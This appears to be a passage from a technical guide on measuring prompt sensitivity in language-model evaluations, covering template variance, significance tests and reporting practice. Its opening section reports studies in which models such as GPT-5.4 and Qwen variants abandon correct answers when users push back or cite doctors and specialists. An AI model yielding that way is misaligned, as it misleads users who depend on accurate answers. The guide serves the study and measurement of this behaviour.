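Evidence on current closed models is thin, and it concerns pushback in general more than credentials. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and six open models. After a model chose one of four options, the user suggested a fifth, which was always wrong. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 switched when it had chosen the same option in all 50 earlier runs, and when it had not.

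| Questions | Same answer every time | Answers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% |

A model that treats the user's suggestion as evidence should switch more often when it is unsure. Switching in 17% of diagnosis questions despite giving the same answer 50 times is harder to defend, although some of the first answers were wrong, so not every switch replaced a correct answer. Guo and colleagues report that models switched more often when the user appeared more expert, whether or not the models had been certain. This is evidence against the view that the user's own expertise hardly matters.

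*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in to users, but it tested five levels of pressure on only ten patient records, too few to estimate a rate. In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) included Gemini 2.5 Pro in a test that compared a "confident Medical Expert" with an "anecdotal Layperson". These personas again differ in both profession and confidence, so the test can't separate the two effects, and the published scores average the personas together.

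### Pushback on yes/no questions

When a question has only two options, "I don't think that's right" also tells the model which answer the user prefers, whereas with four options a user can object without naming another answer. Yao and colleagues found that naming an alternative usually overturns more answers than a bare objection, and the base models resisted bare objections less on a dataset with two options. Rates from multiple-choice tests may therefore understate the problem for yes/no items.

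Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, asked models 400 yes/no questions about medical scans. After a correct answer, a scripted user argued for the opposite one for up to ten turns. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave up about 46% of its correct answers when the user claimed no authority, about 74% when the user cited a neighbour, then a nurse, then the user's doctor, and about 91% when the user cited specialists. For Qwen3-VL-8B the figures were about 60%, 48% and 78%, so citing a neighbour, a nurse and a doctor worked less well than claiming no authority.

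These scripts differ in much more than the authority they cite. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B in the system prompt that any documents in the test were synthetic and that no answer would affect real care lowered the specialist figure from 78% to 47%, even in conversations where the user showed no document. Evaluators should therefore keep the system prompt identical in every condition and publish it.

### Varying profession, confidence and claim separately

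The simplest method is to build the opening from parts and change one part at a time. For the artery item, where the correct answer is "no", the wrong claims would look like this.

| | Less confident | More confident |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated profession | I'm an architect. I think the answer is probably yes. | I'm an architect. I think the answer is definitely yes. |
| Relevant profession | I'm a doctor. I think the answer is probably yes. | I'm a doctor. I think the answer is definitely yes. |

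Replacing "yes" with "no" gives the correct claims, and deleting the second sentence gives the versions without a claim. Adding "I have a question" as a third, neutral opening brings the total to 3 × (2 × 2 + 1) = 15 prompts per item. A study that also tests the effect of the claim's source should use "I read online that" with both professions.

The versions without a claim are necessary because a profession can change the answer even when the user states no opinion. Write *E* for the share of items answered wrongly. Then the extra influence that a doctor's wrong claim has is

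[*E*(doctor, wrong claim) − *E*(doctor, no claim)] − [*E*(architect, wrong claim) − *E*(architect, no claim)]

These error rates are invented.

| | No claim | Wrong claim | Correct claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm an architect | 10% | 16% | 7% |
| I'm a doctor | 11% | 22% | 4% |

A wrong claim raises the error rate by 11 points when it comes from the doctor and by 6 when it comes from the architect, so the credential accounts for 5 of the 11 points. Correct claims also help more when they come from the doctor, lowering the error rate by 7 points instead of 3. In this example, the doctor's opinions reduce overall error as long as more than about 61% of them are right. A test with only wrong claims would not measure this benefit.

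Every item should appear with a correct claim and, separately, with a wrong one. If the user always asserted "yes", a model that followed the user would look the same as one that tends to answer "yes" anyway.

The evaluator can test claims made after the model answers by sending the same sentences as a second message, using only items that the model answered correctly in several earlier runs. In some conversations, the second message should instead be neutral, such as "Please give your final answer", because being asked again may be enough to change a model's answer. Each profession and level of confidence also needs at least two wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrase like "I can tell you that".

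## Measuring how much the prompt contributes to a score

The 15 prompts from the last example would give 15 scores, few of them identical. Some of the differences would come from randomness in the model's replies rather than the prompts. A different set of questions would also change the scores. An evaluator can estimate each of these sources of variation separately. When an evaluation uses only one prompt template, the choice of template can easily be the largest source, and adding more questions doesn't reduce it.

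### Three sources of variation

Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 yes/no items with one template. That score depends on which items the evaluator drew, which template they wrote, and randomness in the model's answers. Varying one of these while keeping the others fixed shows how much it affects the score.

| What the evaluator repeats | What stays the same | What the spread in scores shows |
|---|---|---|
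| The same prompts, run again | Items and template | Randomness in generation |
| The same items in new templates | Items | The effect of the template, plus randomness in generation |
| New items in the same template | Template | The effect of which items were drawn, plus randomness in generation |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between repeated answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation between samples of questions. Rerunning a fixed set of questions measures prediction noise directly, but the evaluator has to infer data noise from how much the scores vary between questions.

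Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If each of *n* items runs *K* times, then

variance of the average score = (variance between items + random variance within items / *K*) / *n*

Running each item more than once reduces only the random variance within items. For right/wrong marks, that variance is half the share of marks that change between two identical runs. In one of Miller's examples, a third of marks change, and running each item twice cuts the total variance by a third. If accuracy is 80% and only 4% of marks change between runs, even unlimited repeats would cut the total variance by only an eighth.

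Setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero doesn't solve the problem. In a true/false example, Miller shows that this can triple the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays at 1/4, because the variance from random output falls from 1/6 to zero, but averaging repeated runs can no longer reduce it. In another example, setting the temperature to zero raises the average score from 67% to 75%. Evaluators should therefore use the temperature that users will get.

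### The error of an average score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value it estimates. For a score averaged over several templates, it is roughly

standard error ≈ √(item variance / number of items + template variance / number of templates)

When each item is marked right or wrong and accuracy is *p*, the item variance is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.16 at 80% accuracy. With 1,000 items, variation among items alone gives a standard error of √(0.16 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points.

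Suppose the model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points across templates. The variance is 1.6 squared points from items and 9 from templates, so a score from one template has a standard error of √(1.6 + 9) = 3.26 points. Averaging over 12 templates reduces the template variance to 9/12 = 0.75 and the standard error to √(1.6 + 0.75) = 1.53 points.

| Items | 1 template | 4 templates | 12 templates |
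|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.92 | 2.94 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.96 | 1.53 |
| 4,000 | 3.07 | 1.63 | 1.07 |

Every item uses the same template, so if that template lowers the model's accuracy by 3 points, adding items can't bring the error in the first column below 3 points. More items narrow the interval around the score, but that interval still centres on the accuracy for that one template.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this problem with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. Three judge models scored 4,676 of these contests under five instructions each. When 95% confidence intervals were computed from one judge, one instruction and 2,000 contests, only 78% of them contained the overall average. With fewer contests, the intervals were wider and contained the average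 more often.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a more extreme case for probes, which estimate a property of a model from its internal states. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of a measurement with one prompt template was 0.018. It would have risen to only 0.021 with unlimited items, but to 0.541 with unlimited templates.

### What the short formula assumes

The formula assumes that the templates are independent draws from the population of templates the evaluator cares about. It also assumes that the items are independent, which fails if several questions share a passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 points on RACE-H.

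The formula also doesn't separate differences in item difficulty from cases where a template helps on some items and hurts on others. Messing's fuller version does. In simplified form, for *n* items, *T* templates and *R* runs of each combination,

variance = item / *n* + template / *T* + combination / (*nT*) + randomness / (*nTR*)

Suppose the 0.16 consists of 0.11 for item difficulty, 0.03 for combinations of item and template, and 0.02 for randomness. With 1,000 items, 12 templates and one run, the standard error is then 1.38 points instead of 1.53. The short formula slightly overestimates the error here because it doesn't account for the extra templates averaging out the last two parts.

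An evaluator who needs only the average can also make far fewer calls. Running 4,000 items through all 12 templates takes 48,000 calls. Randomly assigning each item to one template takes 4,000, and the standard error is still √(0.4 + 0.75) = 1.07 points, compared with 3.07 if all 4,000 calls use a single template. But no item appears in two templates, so the evaluator can't calculate a flip rate, and each template's own score rests on only about 333 items.

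### Comparing two prompts on the same items

Suppose that changing the prompt turns 60 of 1,000 items from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. The net loss is 2 points, and the flip rate in correctness is 10%. McNemar's test shows whether the imbalance between 60 and 40 is larger than chance would easily produce. It ignores the other 900 items, because their marks are the same under both prompts. If neither prompt were better, each of the 100 changed items would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Writing *b* and *c* for the two counts,

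χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 20² / 100 = 4.0

This gives *p* ≈ 0.046, meaning that equally good prompts would produce an imbalance at least this large about 4.6% of the time.

Whether *p* falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 here depends on which version of the test is used. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a corrected version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. For this example, the corrected statistic is 3.61 and *p* is about 0.057. The exact coin-toss calculation, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two models, also gives 0.057. *evalci* (2026) describes software that uses the exact calculation when fewer than 25 items change and the corrected formula otherwise. An evaluator should therefore choose the version before seeing the results.

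Pairing the answers by item makes the comparison much more precise. If the accuracies are 80% and 78%, the difference has a standard error of 1.82 points when the two prompts are treated as if they were tested on separate sets of items. Pairing lowers it to 1.00 point, because each item's difficulty affects both prompts and largely cancels out. The 95% interval for the drop in accuracy then runs from just above 0 to just under 4 points.

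McNemar's test detects only a net change, so 50 flips each way would give a statistic of zero. The flip rate also includes random changes. If the new wording flips 10% of the marks but rerunning the first prompt flips 4%, the wording accounts for only about 6 of the 10 points. McNemar's test also works for the yes-rate, with *b* as the number of answers that change from "yes" to "no" and *c* as the number that change from "no" to "yes".

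A statistically significant difference between two prompts applies only to those prompts. To show that putting the question first lowers accuracy in general, an evaluator needs several pairs of templates that differ only in order.

### Testing many prompts

Twelve templates make 66 pairs. If all 12 were equally good, testing every pair at the 0.05 level would still produce about three significant results on average.

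The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Signs of Struggle* (2025) applies it to three McNemar tests comparing methods for spotting distorted thinking in text, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0167. The three *p*-values were 0.0046, 0.0637 and 0.3424, so only the first difference counted as significant. The *p* of 0.046 from the example above would no longer be significant if the evaluator added a second test.

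The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of having any false alarms. The evaluator sorts the *m* results from the smallest *p* to the largest, compares the *i*-th with 0.05 × *i* / *m*, and counts every result up to the last one that passes as significant. With *p*-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.030 and 0.200, the first three are significant, but only the first would be under Bonferroni. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) uses this correction for zero-shot comparisons between models.

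Neither correction accounts for the gain from reporting only the best-scoring template. Messing gives the expected gain from publishing only the best of several results as their standard deviation multiplied by the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. With 12 templates and a standard deviation of 3 points, the best should score about 1.63 × 3 = 4.9 points above the average template. An evaluator can measure the winning template's actual performance by running it again on new items.

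### Crossed designs and mixed-effects models

In a crossed design, every item appears in every template. This shows whether a template is worse overall or only on certain items. It also gives the flip rate for every pair of templates.

A mixed-effects model analyses all these results together. For right/wrong marks, it describes each answer as

log odds of a right answer = overall level + item effect + template effect + effect of the combination

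Easier items and better templates each raise the odds of a right answer, regardless of the other. For example, a template effect of +0.5 log-odds raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 62% on a hard item and from 80% to 87% on an easier one.

A mixed-effects model includes both random and fixed effects. Items and templates are random effects, which means they are treated as samples from larger groups, so the analysis estimates how much scores vary across templates instead of testing 66 pairs of them. Things the evaluator chose deliberately, such as the language model, the passage order or the claim "I'm a doctor", are fixed effects, and the analysis estimates each one directly.

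In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues recommend this type of model for benchmark scores and apply it to results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. NIST, which published the report, says the method often gives narrower intervals than simple averages but depends on more assumptions about the data.

In one of their examples, which is close to a yes/no test, the language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about small tables and one asking whether an argument was logically valid. The models were less consistent when answering the same logic question repeatedly, while more of the variation on the table questions came from some questions being harder than others. The average scores don't show this difference.

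### Why estimates of the prompt's share disagree

Messing ran a crossed test on 200 MMLU questions with four prompts and found that the prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the prompts. Romanou and colleagues found a far larger share, about half for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

These percentages measure different things. Romanou and colleagues analyze individual answers. If a model answers an item correctly under a share *p* of the prompts, that item adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the prompt's part of the variance. Like the flip rate, their figure includes changes that cancel out in the average.

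The two kinds of share can differ widely. With the invented components from earlier, changes within items make up 0.05 of the 0.16 variance in single answers, or 31%, but only about 5% of the squared error of a score from one template and 1,000 items. The template's overall effect has a variance of 0.0009, which is under 1% of the variance in single answers but 85% of that score's squared error. A "prompt share" is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says whether it means the share for single answers or for the average, and how many items and templates the average covers.

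The choice of prompts also affects the prompt's measured share. Romanou and colleagues included typos and stray punctuation, while Messing required every prompt to keep the same answer format. Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many replies reached the length limit before giving an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%.

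### Estimating 100 templates from a fraction of the runs

Running 100 templates on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would take 1.4 million calls for each model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that runs a small part of these template-question pairs and predicts the results for the rest.

1. The method picks combinations of template and item so that each template, and each item, runs about equally often.
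2. It uses the results to estimate a quality *θ* for each template and a difficulty *β* for each item. The chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *β*))). This is the Rasch model, which educational researchers use to score exams. With *θ* = 1 and *β* = −0.4, the chance is 80%.
3. For each template, it combines the real marks with predictions for the items that never ran. Suppose a template gets 85% on the 2% of items it ran on, and the model predicts 78% for the rest. Its estimated score is 0.02 × 85 + 0.98 × 78 = 78.1%.
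4. The 100 estimated scores then show the median template and the weak and strong ends of the range.

More elaborate versions also estimate a template's quality from its text, so that similar templates can share information.

Maia Polo and colleagues checked the method against complete results from three benchmarks. They report accurate estimates for 100 MMLU templates using only as many model calls as two to four ordinary single-template runs. Estimating the middle of the score range took the fewest calls, often only 200 for a subject or task, while estimating the extremes took more. In a separate test, they varied the instruction to a judge model in 100 ways and used about 2% of the possible calls. The average error in the estimated win rates was 1.2 to 1.4 points, compared with 6.5 to 7.7 when they averaged the available marks for each instruction.

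PromptEval saves less when there are few templates, and its advantage over simple averaging was smaller with 20 templates. The Rasch model assumes that a better template is better on every item. A template that helps on half the items and hurts on the other half would look neutral, so PromptEval is suitable for estimating average scores but not flip rates. Somebody must also supply the templates, which Maia Polo and colleagues describe as the main remaining difficulty.

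The full MMLU results show why spreads on small tests should be interpreted carefully. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the choice of template made little difference, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst of the 100 templates averaged about 10 points for most models. Subjects average about 250 questions each. On a test of that size, with the invented components above, chance and item-specific effects alone would produce a gap of about 7 points between the best and worst of 100 templates that were equally good overall.

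Nobody has found a reliable way to predict which wordings will fail without running them. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) tested prediction methods on 11,469 trivia and multi-step questions, with nine rewordings of each. On the trivia questions, the best method predicted whether a model would answer correctly only about 66% of the time. A language model asked to make the prediction itself was right about half the time.

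### What ProSA and POSIX measure

Two published indices reduce prompt sensitivity to one number, but they can rank models in opposite orders.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, compare the marks for every pair of prompts. If an item is right under *j* of 12 prompts, its score is

*j*(12 − *j*) / 66

The index is the average of the item scores. Each item is scored with the SyPS calculation from the previous section, applied to correctness, so an item answered correctly under 9 prompts scores 27/66, or 0.41.

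Zhuo and colleagues generally treat an index below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness. However, a model that averages more than 95% accuracy over the 12 prompts must score below 0.1, because it makes too few errors for many pairs to differ. Comparisons are therefore fairest between models of similar accuracy. The prompts also included role-play and emotional appeals, so the published values reflect the effects of more than paraphrasing.

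POSIX uses probabilities instead of marks. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, take the response *y*ⱼ that a model gives to prompt *x*ⱼ and measure how much its probability changes under another prompt *x*ᵢ. For *N* prompts,

*ψ* = 1 / (*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σ |log *P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) − log *P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)| / *L*ⱼ

where the sum covers every ordered pair of prompts and *L*ⱼ is the length of the response in tokens. POSIX is the average of *ψ* over all items.

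The two invented cases below use yes/no items, one-token answers and "yes" as the correct answer.

| Probability of "yes" under the first prompt | Under the second prompt | ProSA | POSIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.41 |
| 52% | 48% | 1 | 0.08 |

In the first case, the model answers "yes" to both prompts but assigns that answer a much lower probability under the second, a change that only POSIX detects. In the second case, a tiny shift in probability flips the answer, so the ProSA score is the highest possible and the POSIX score is low. ProSA is closer to what a user would notice, but POSIX can reveal instability before any answer changes.

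POSIX needs no reference answers, so it works on unlabelled questions, but it requires the probability of every response, which many closed models don't provide. ProSA uses written answers, but they must be scored, and it doesn't detect a change from one wrong answer to another. This last limitation doesn't affect yes/no items with readable answers, because each has only one wrong answer.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models with seven or eight billion parameters. On zero-shot MMLU questions, changing the template gave POSIX values of 0.81 to 1.67, while paraphrasing gave 0.11 to 0.83. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had a larger effect than changing the template for seven of the eight models. The high template values may partly reflect changes in the form of the answer, since POSIX rises if one template leads to "A" and another to "(A)". POSIX therefore can't replace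 checking whether the answers themselves changed.

### What an interval from hand-picked templates covers

The formulas treat templates as a random sample, but evaluators usually write them or choose them from earlier work. Nobody has a list of all possible templates to draw from. If someone writes 12 careful English templates, the interval describes how the score might vary across other careful English templates by similar writers. It doesn't cover templates with typos or in other languages. Drawing the wordings at random from real users' messages would come closer to a random sample.

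Templates built from shared parts also give less information than the same number of independent templates. Combining three instructions with four layouts makes 12 templates, but only three instructions are tested. If the whole 3-point standard deviation came from the instruction, the standard error with 1,000 items would be √(1.6 + 9/3) = 2.14 points, rather than the 1.53 points for 12 independent templates. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* used 36 templates built by crossing two sets of six. Treating them as independent gave a reliability of 0.629, whereas the correct analysis gave 0.257.

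If a product will always use one template, the evaluator does not need to generalise to others and should test that template alone. The formula then has no template term, and the standard error for 1,000 items is 1.26 points.

### How many items, templates and repeats to use

The best mix of items, prompts and repeated runs depends on which source of variation is largest, so a small crossed pilot is worth running. In Messing's MMLU test, running each item three times under one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a pilot-based plan with the same number of calls. That plan put new items first and added prompts once the 200 items ran out.

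For a general yes/no evaluation, these numbers are a reasonable start.

- **Pilot:** 200 items in 12 templates, run twice, takes 4,800 calls. Some spread between templates will be chance. With the invented components above, templates that were equally good overall would still differ by a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A mixed-effects model separates this from real differences.
- **Templates:** Use 10 to 12 with different instructions. If 12 templates show a true standard deviation estimated at 3 points, the 95% interval for it runs from about 2.1 to 5.1, assuming roughly normal variation. With four templates, it runs from 1.7 to 11.2, which is too wide for planning.
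- **Items for comparing models:** Miller calculates that 969 independent questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, under plausible assumptions about how much two models' scores vary.
- **Items for comparing two prompts:** The number needed for the same 80% chance is about 7.85 × flip rate in correctness / difference². With a 10% flip rate and a 2-point difference, that is about 2,000 items. The 1,000 items in the McNemar example would detect such a difference only about half the time.
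- **Repeats:** Run a random 200 items three to five times with the same prompt to measure randomness. Repeat the whole test only if many answers change between these runs, since extra calls usually do more good on new items or templates.

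## Reporting the variation in a benchmark result

Testing two models with 12 templates produces 24 scores, but a results table usually has room for only one per model. The choice of score can decide which model looks better. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Readers can judge such a claim only if they also have the prompts, the settings and the other scores.

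### What to publish with a score

To judge whether a score applies to their own use, readers must be able to rebuild the prompt. The simplest way to help them is to print one complete prompt exactly as the evaluator sent it, followed by the text of every other template. The complete prompt shows the passage order, any system prompt and any information about the user.

Even the full prompt may not include everything the model receives. Mizrahi and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their main test partly because providers of closed models reportedly add text to users' prompts. The report should therefore also give the model's exact version, the date and the company that served the model. Two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced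 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from Britain, Japan, the United States and elsewhere.

The reader also needs the scoring rule, the number of unreadable replies, and the number of templates and repeated runs. The number of templates matters most for the best and worst scores, because the lowest of 50 scores will usually be lower than the lowest of five, even for the same model. Rankings are easy to understand as counts, such as "Model A scored higher than Model B under 9 of the 12 templates."

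The Network's guidance suggests using mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk. The paraphrases behind a worst-case figure need careful checking, since a single bad one can produce the lowest score. Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing incorrect paraphrases hardly changed how their summary metrics ranked the models, and they suggest that manual checking may be unnecessary. That suggestion doesn't extend to worst-case figures, because none of their metrics uses the worst score.

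### Average, best and combined scores

Mizrahi and colleagues propose three ways to summarise a model's scores over several templates. If *aᵢ* is its accuracy under template *i*, and there are *T* templates, then

average performance: AvgP = (1/*T*) Σ *aᵢ*

maximum performance: MaxP = the largest *aᵢ*

combined performance score: CPS = MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP))

The part in brackets, which they call saturation, is 1 when every template gives the same score and falls as the gap between the best score and the average grows. These scores are invented.

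| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | AvgP | MaxP | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 70% | 68% | 66% | 74% | 92% | 75% |
| Model B | 82% | 80% | 79% | 79% | 80% | 82% | 80% |

For a company building one product with a fixed template, Model A is the better choice, provided that template 1 does as well on new items. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend MaxP for this case. They recommend AvgP, on which Model B leads, for developers presenting a new model, because other people will use the model with prompts the developers never saw. They suggest CPS when choosing a model for a platform with many uses, such as a chatbot whose users write their own prompts.

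The gap between the two metrics can be much wider in practice. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place on MaxP, at 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. A model that can find a rhyme under one instruction can presumably do so under another, so the low averages probably reflect failures to follow some instructions, or answers that the scoring program didn't recognise.

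CPS adds less than it seems to. Rearranging the formula gives

CPS = AvgP + (1 − MaxP)(MaxP − AvgP)

so CPS always lies between the average and the best score. It can exceed the average by at most ((1 − AvgP)/2)², which is 17 points for a model that averages 17% but only one point for a model that averages 80%. On a yes/no benchmark, where a useful model should score well above 50%, CPS will be almost the same as the average.

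The CPS can also fall when the best template improves. With an average of 80%, a best score of 90% gives a CPS of 81.0%, but a best score of 98% gives 80.4%. For most yes/no evaluations, the average and worst scores, reported side by side, are easier to interpret than the CPS.

### One public template or a set of them

Using a single template takes less compute than using several, and if the benchmark's creators publish it, anyone can test a new model and compare the result with older scores. MMLU, HELM and BIG-bench, three widely used benchmark collections, each supplied one instruction template per task.

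Giving every model the same template can still favor some models over others. Mizrahi and colleagues compared each model's score under a benchmark's original instructions with its average over their paraphrases. On two simple language tasks, Alpaca-13B scored about 1.8 and 2.4 standard deviations above its average when given the original instructions, while MPT-7B scored about 2.0 and 2.1 below its average. On most tasks, the top three models under the original instructions weren't the top three by average or best score.

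With the original instructions, OpenAI's older models also scored above the estimated average in 72.5% of cases. The instructions added 21 points on average for davinci. Developers can easily train a model on a single public template, deliberately or by accident.

Giving each question one template at random lets an evaluation use several templates at no more cost per pass than an ordinary one-template test. Mizrahi and colleagues did this 20 times to estimate the averages for OpenAI's models, though the method can't give a reliable worst case. Running every question under every template is expensive, and they estimated that their full suite would cost thousands of dollars on GPT-4.

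The best default is probably to test every model on the same fixed, public set of 10 or 12 templates, including the benchmark's original one. Reporting the original template's score separately lets readers compare it with earlier results.

Under the Network's guidance, evaluators may adapt the prompt to each model when they want to find out what it can do at its best, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities. They should always score outputs in the same way.

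GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A setup includes much more than wording, so the gap of almost 30 points isn't an estimate of prompt sensitivity. The standard score can be compared with other models' standard scores, while the adapted score shows what Astra can do under conditions that suit it. Reporting only the 100% would invite unfair comparisons with models that had no adapted setup.

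### Choosing a template after seeing the scores

If an evaluator tries many templates and publishes the best score, part of that score is luck. Mizrahi and colleagues had about 240 instructions for each simple language task and scored each instruction on 100 questions. If 240 instructions all had a true accuracy of 50%, and each ran on a separate set of 100 questions, the best would still score about 64% by chance.

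Their search for the best instructions for OpenAI's models has a milder form of this problem. They used a few questions to choose ten finalists, ran those on the remaining questions, and took the highest of the ten scores as the maximum. This maximum was significantly higher than the score under the original instructions in 26 of 40 comparisons, but choosing the highest score probably accounts for some of those results. They advise product developers to check a chosen template on new questions.

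According to the Network's guidance, tuning prompts on the data used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. As a starting point, the guidance recommends exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping 20–30% for the final test. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, that leaves only 200 to 300 for the published score. At 80% accuracy, a score from 250 items has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

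According to the guidance, these percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of items usually matters more. An evaluator could reasonably use 300 items to choose among a dozen templates and keep 700 for the result.

The report should also list the templates the evaluator tried and dropped, with the reasons. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the published template was the only one tried or the best of 50. Writing down the templates and the main metric before the first run is better still.

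### Reporting identity variants separately

It is better to report openings such as "I'm a doctor" or "I didn't finish school" as a separate contrast than to average them with the paraphrases, because different users write them. The same user might write "Answer yes or no" today and "Reply with yes or no" tomorrow, so the effects of wording tend to even out. But a user who always mentions having little education gets the answers associated with that opening every time.

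An average can hide a low score on one version of a test. In the matched-biography experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus averaged 89.1% over the five versions of the science test, which looks like a modest loss, but it scored only 69.3% for the less educated user from Iran. Reporting the worst score without saying which version produced it wouldn't help much either, since readers would assume it came from an awkward wording.

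A mixed set also makes the spread hard to interpret. If an evaluator adds five biographies to five paraphrases, the standard deviation depends on how many of the biographies describe users to whom the model gives worse answers, so readers can't compare it with the spread from another study.

Averaging can make sense when a company wants to predict its product's overall accuracy and knows how often users write each opening, because it can then weight the openings by frequency. But if 2% of users mention having little education and the model is 26 points less accurate for them, overall accuracy falls by only about half a point. The weighted average is therefore a poor test of whether the model treats users equally, even though it forecasts total errors well.

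The report should compare two matched openings across the same templates and give the difference in accuracy, its uncertainty interval and the refusals under each opening. An interval that includes zero doesn't establish equal treatment, because a small test could miss a large gap. To claim that two groups get equally accurate answers, evaluators should decide beforehand how big a gap would matter, then check that the whole interval is within that gap in either direction. They should also report results for prompts in which the user asserts an answer on a separate line.

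### What evaluators disclose now

Researchers have reported the spread over templates since at least 2021, when Sanh, Webson and colleagues gave T0's median accuracy over all the templates for a dataset, along with the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the scores. They also chose not to select templates by score.

Few developers followed them. Mizrahi and colleagues note that the reports introducing LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini didn't disclose the instruction templates used to obtain their scores. Withholding the templates can help keep test material out of training data, but it also prevents anyone from repeating the test.

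NIST's draft guidance of January 2026, which would be voluntary, partly addresses the problem. One of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

The Network's guidance, published in July 2026, builds on that draft. It recommends keeping full logs that include the prompt templates, scoring settings, model version and provider. For repetition, it recommends only running each item several times, so an evaluator could follow it with a single template and publish an interval that is much too narrow.

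Most published results don't follow the guidance on disclosure. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each included the basic settings needed to reproduce it. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported the same result, the outside groups' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none.

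These figures may somewhat understate how often developers report their settings, because the audit draws on a shared database that could omit settings published in an appendix. Even so, readers can't easily compare models if they have to search an appendix for each score.

Independent checks are also rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different prompts could explain some of those gaps, but nobody can check this without seeing the prompts.

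*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers that introduce benchmarks on how fully they describe their own tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four papers on traditional benchmarks averaged 0.66, and eight on benchmarks for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, averaged 0.38. One person did all the scoring, so the exact values are uncertain.

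Lack of software is a weak excuse for not reporting the prompt template. Evaluation programs such as Inspect and Moonshot provide standard logging. The database behind the *Evaluation Cards* audit has a field for the template and can import results from Inspect and two other common programs. An evaluator who uses one of these programs can publish the template with little extra work.

### A sample report

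The benchmark, models and figures in this report are invented.

**Settings**

| | |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1,000 yes/no health questions, each with its own passage; 600 reference answers are "yes" |
| Models | Model A and Model B, both run through their developers' own services on 3–5 November 2026 |
| Prompt order | Passage, question, instruction; no system prompt and nothing about the user |
| Template 1 in full | Passage: [passage] Question: [question] Answer yes or no. |
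| Other templates | 11 further instructions, all written before the first run; full text published with the results |
| Generation | Default temperature, no reasoning, limit of 200 tokens |
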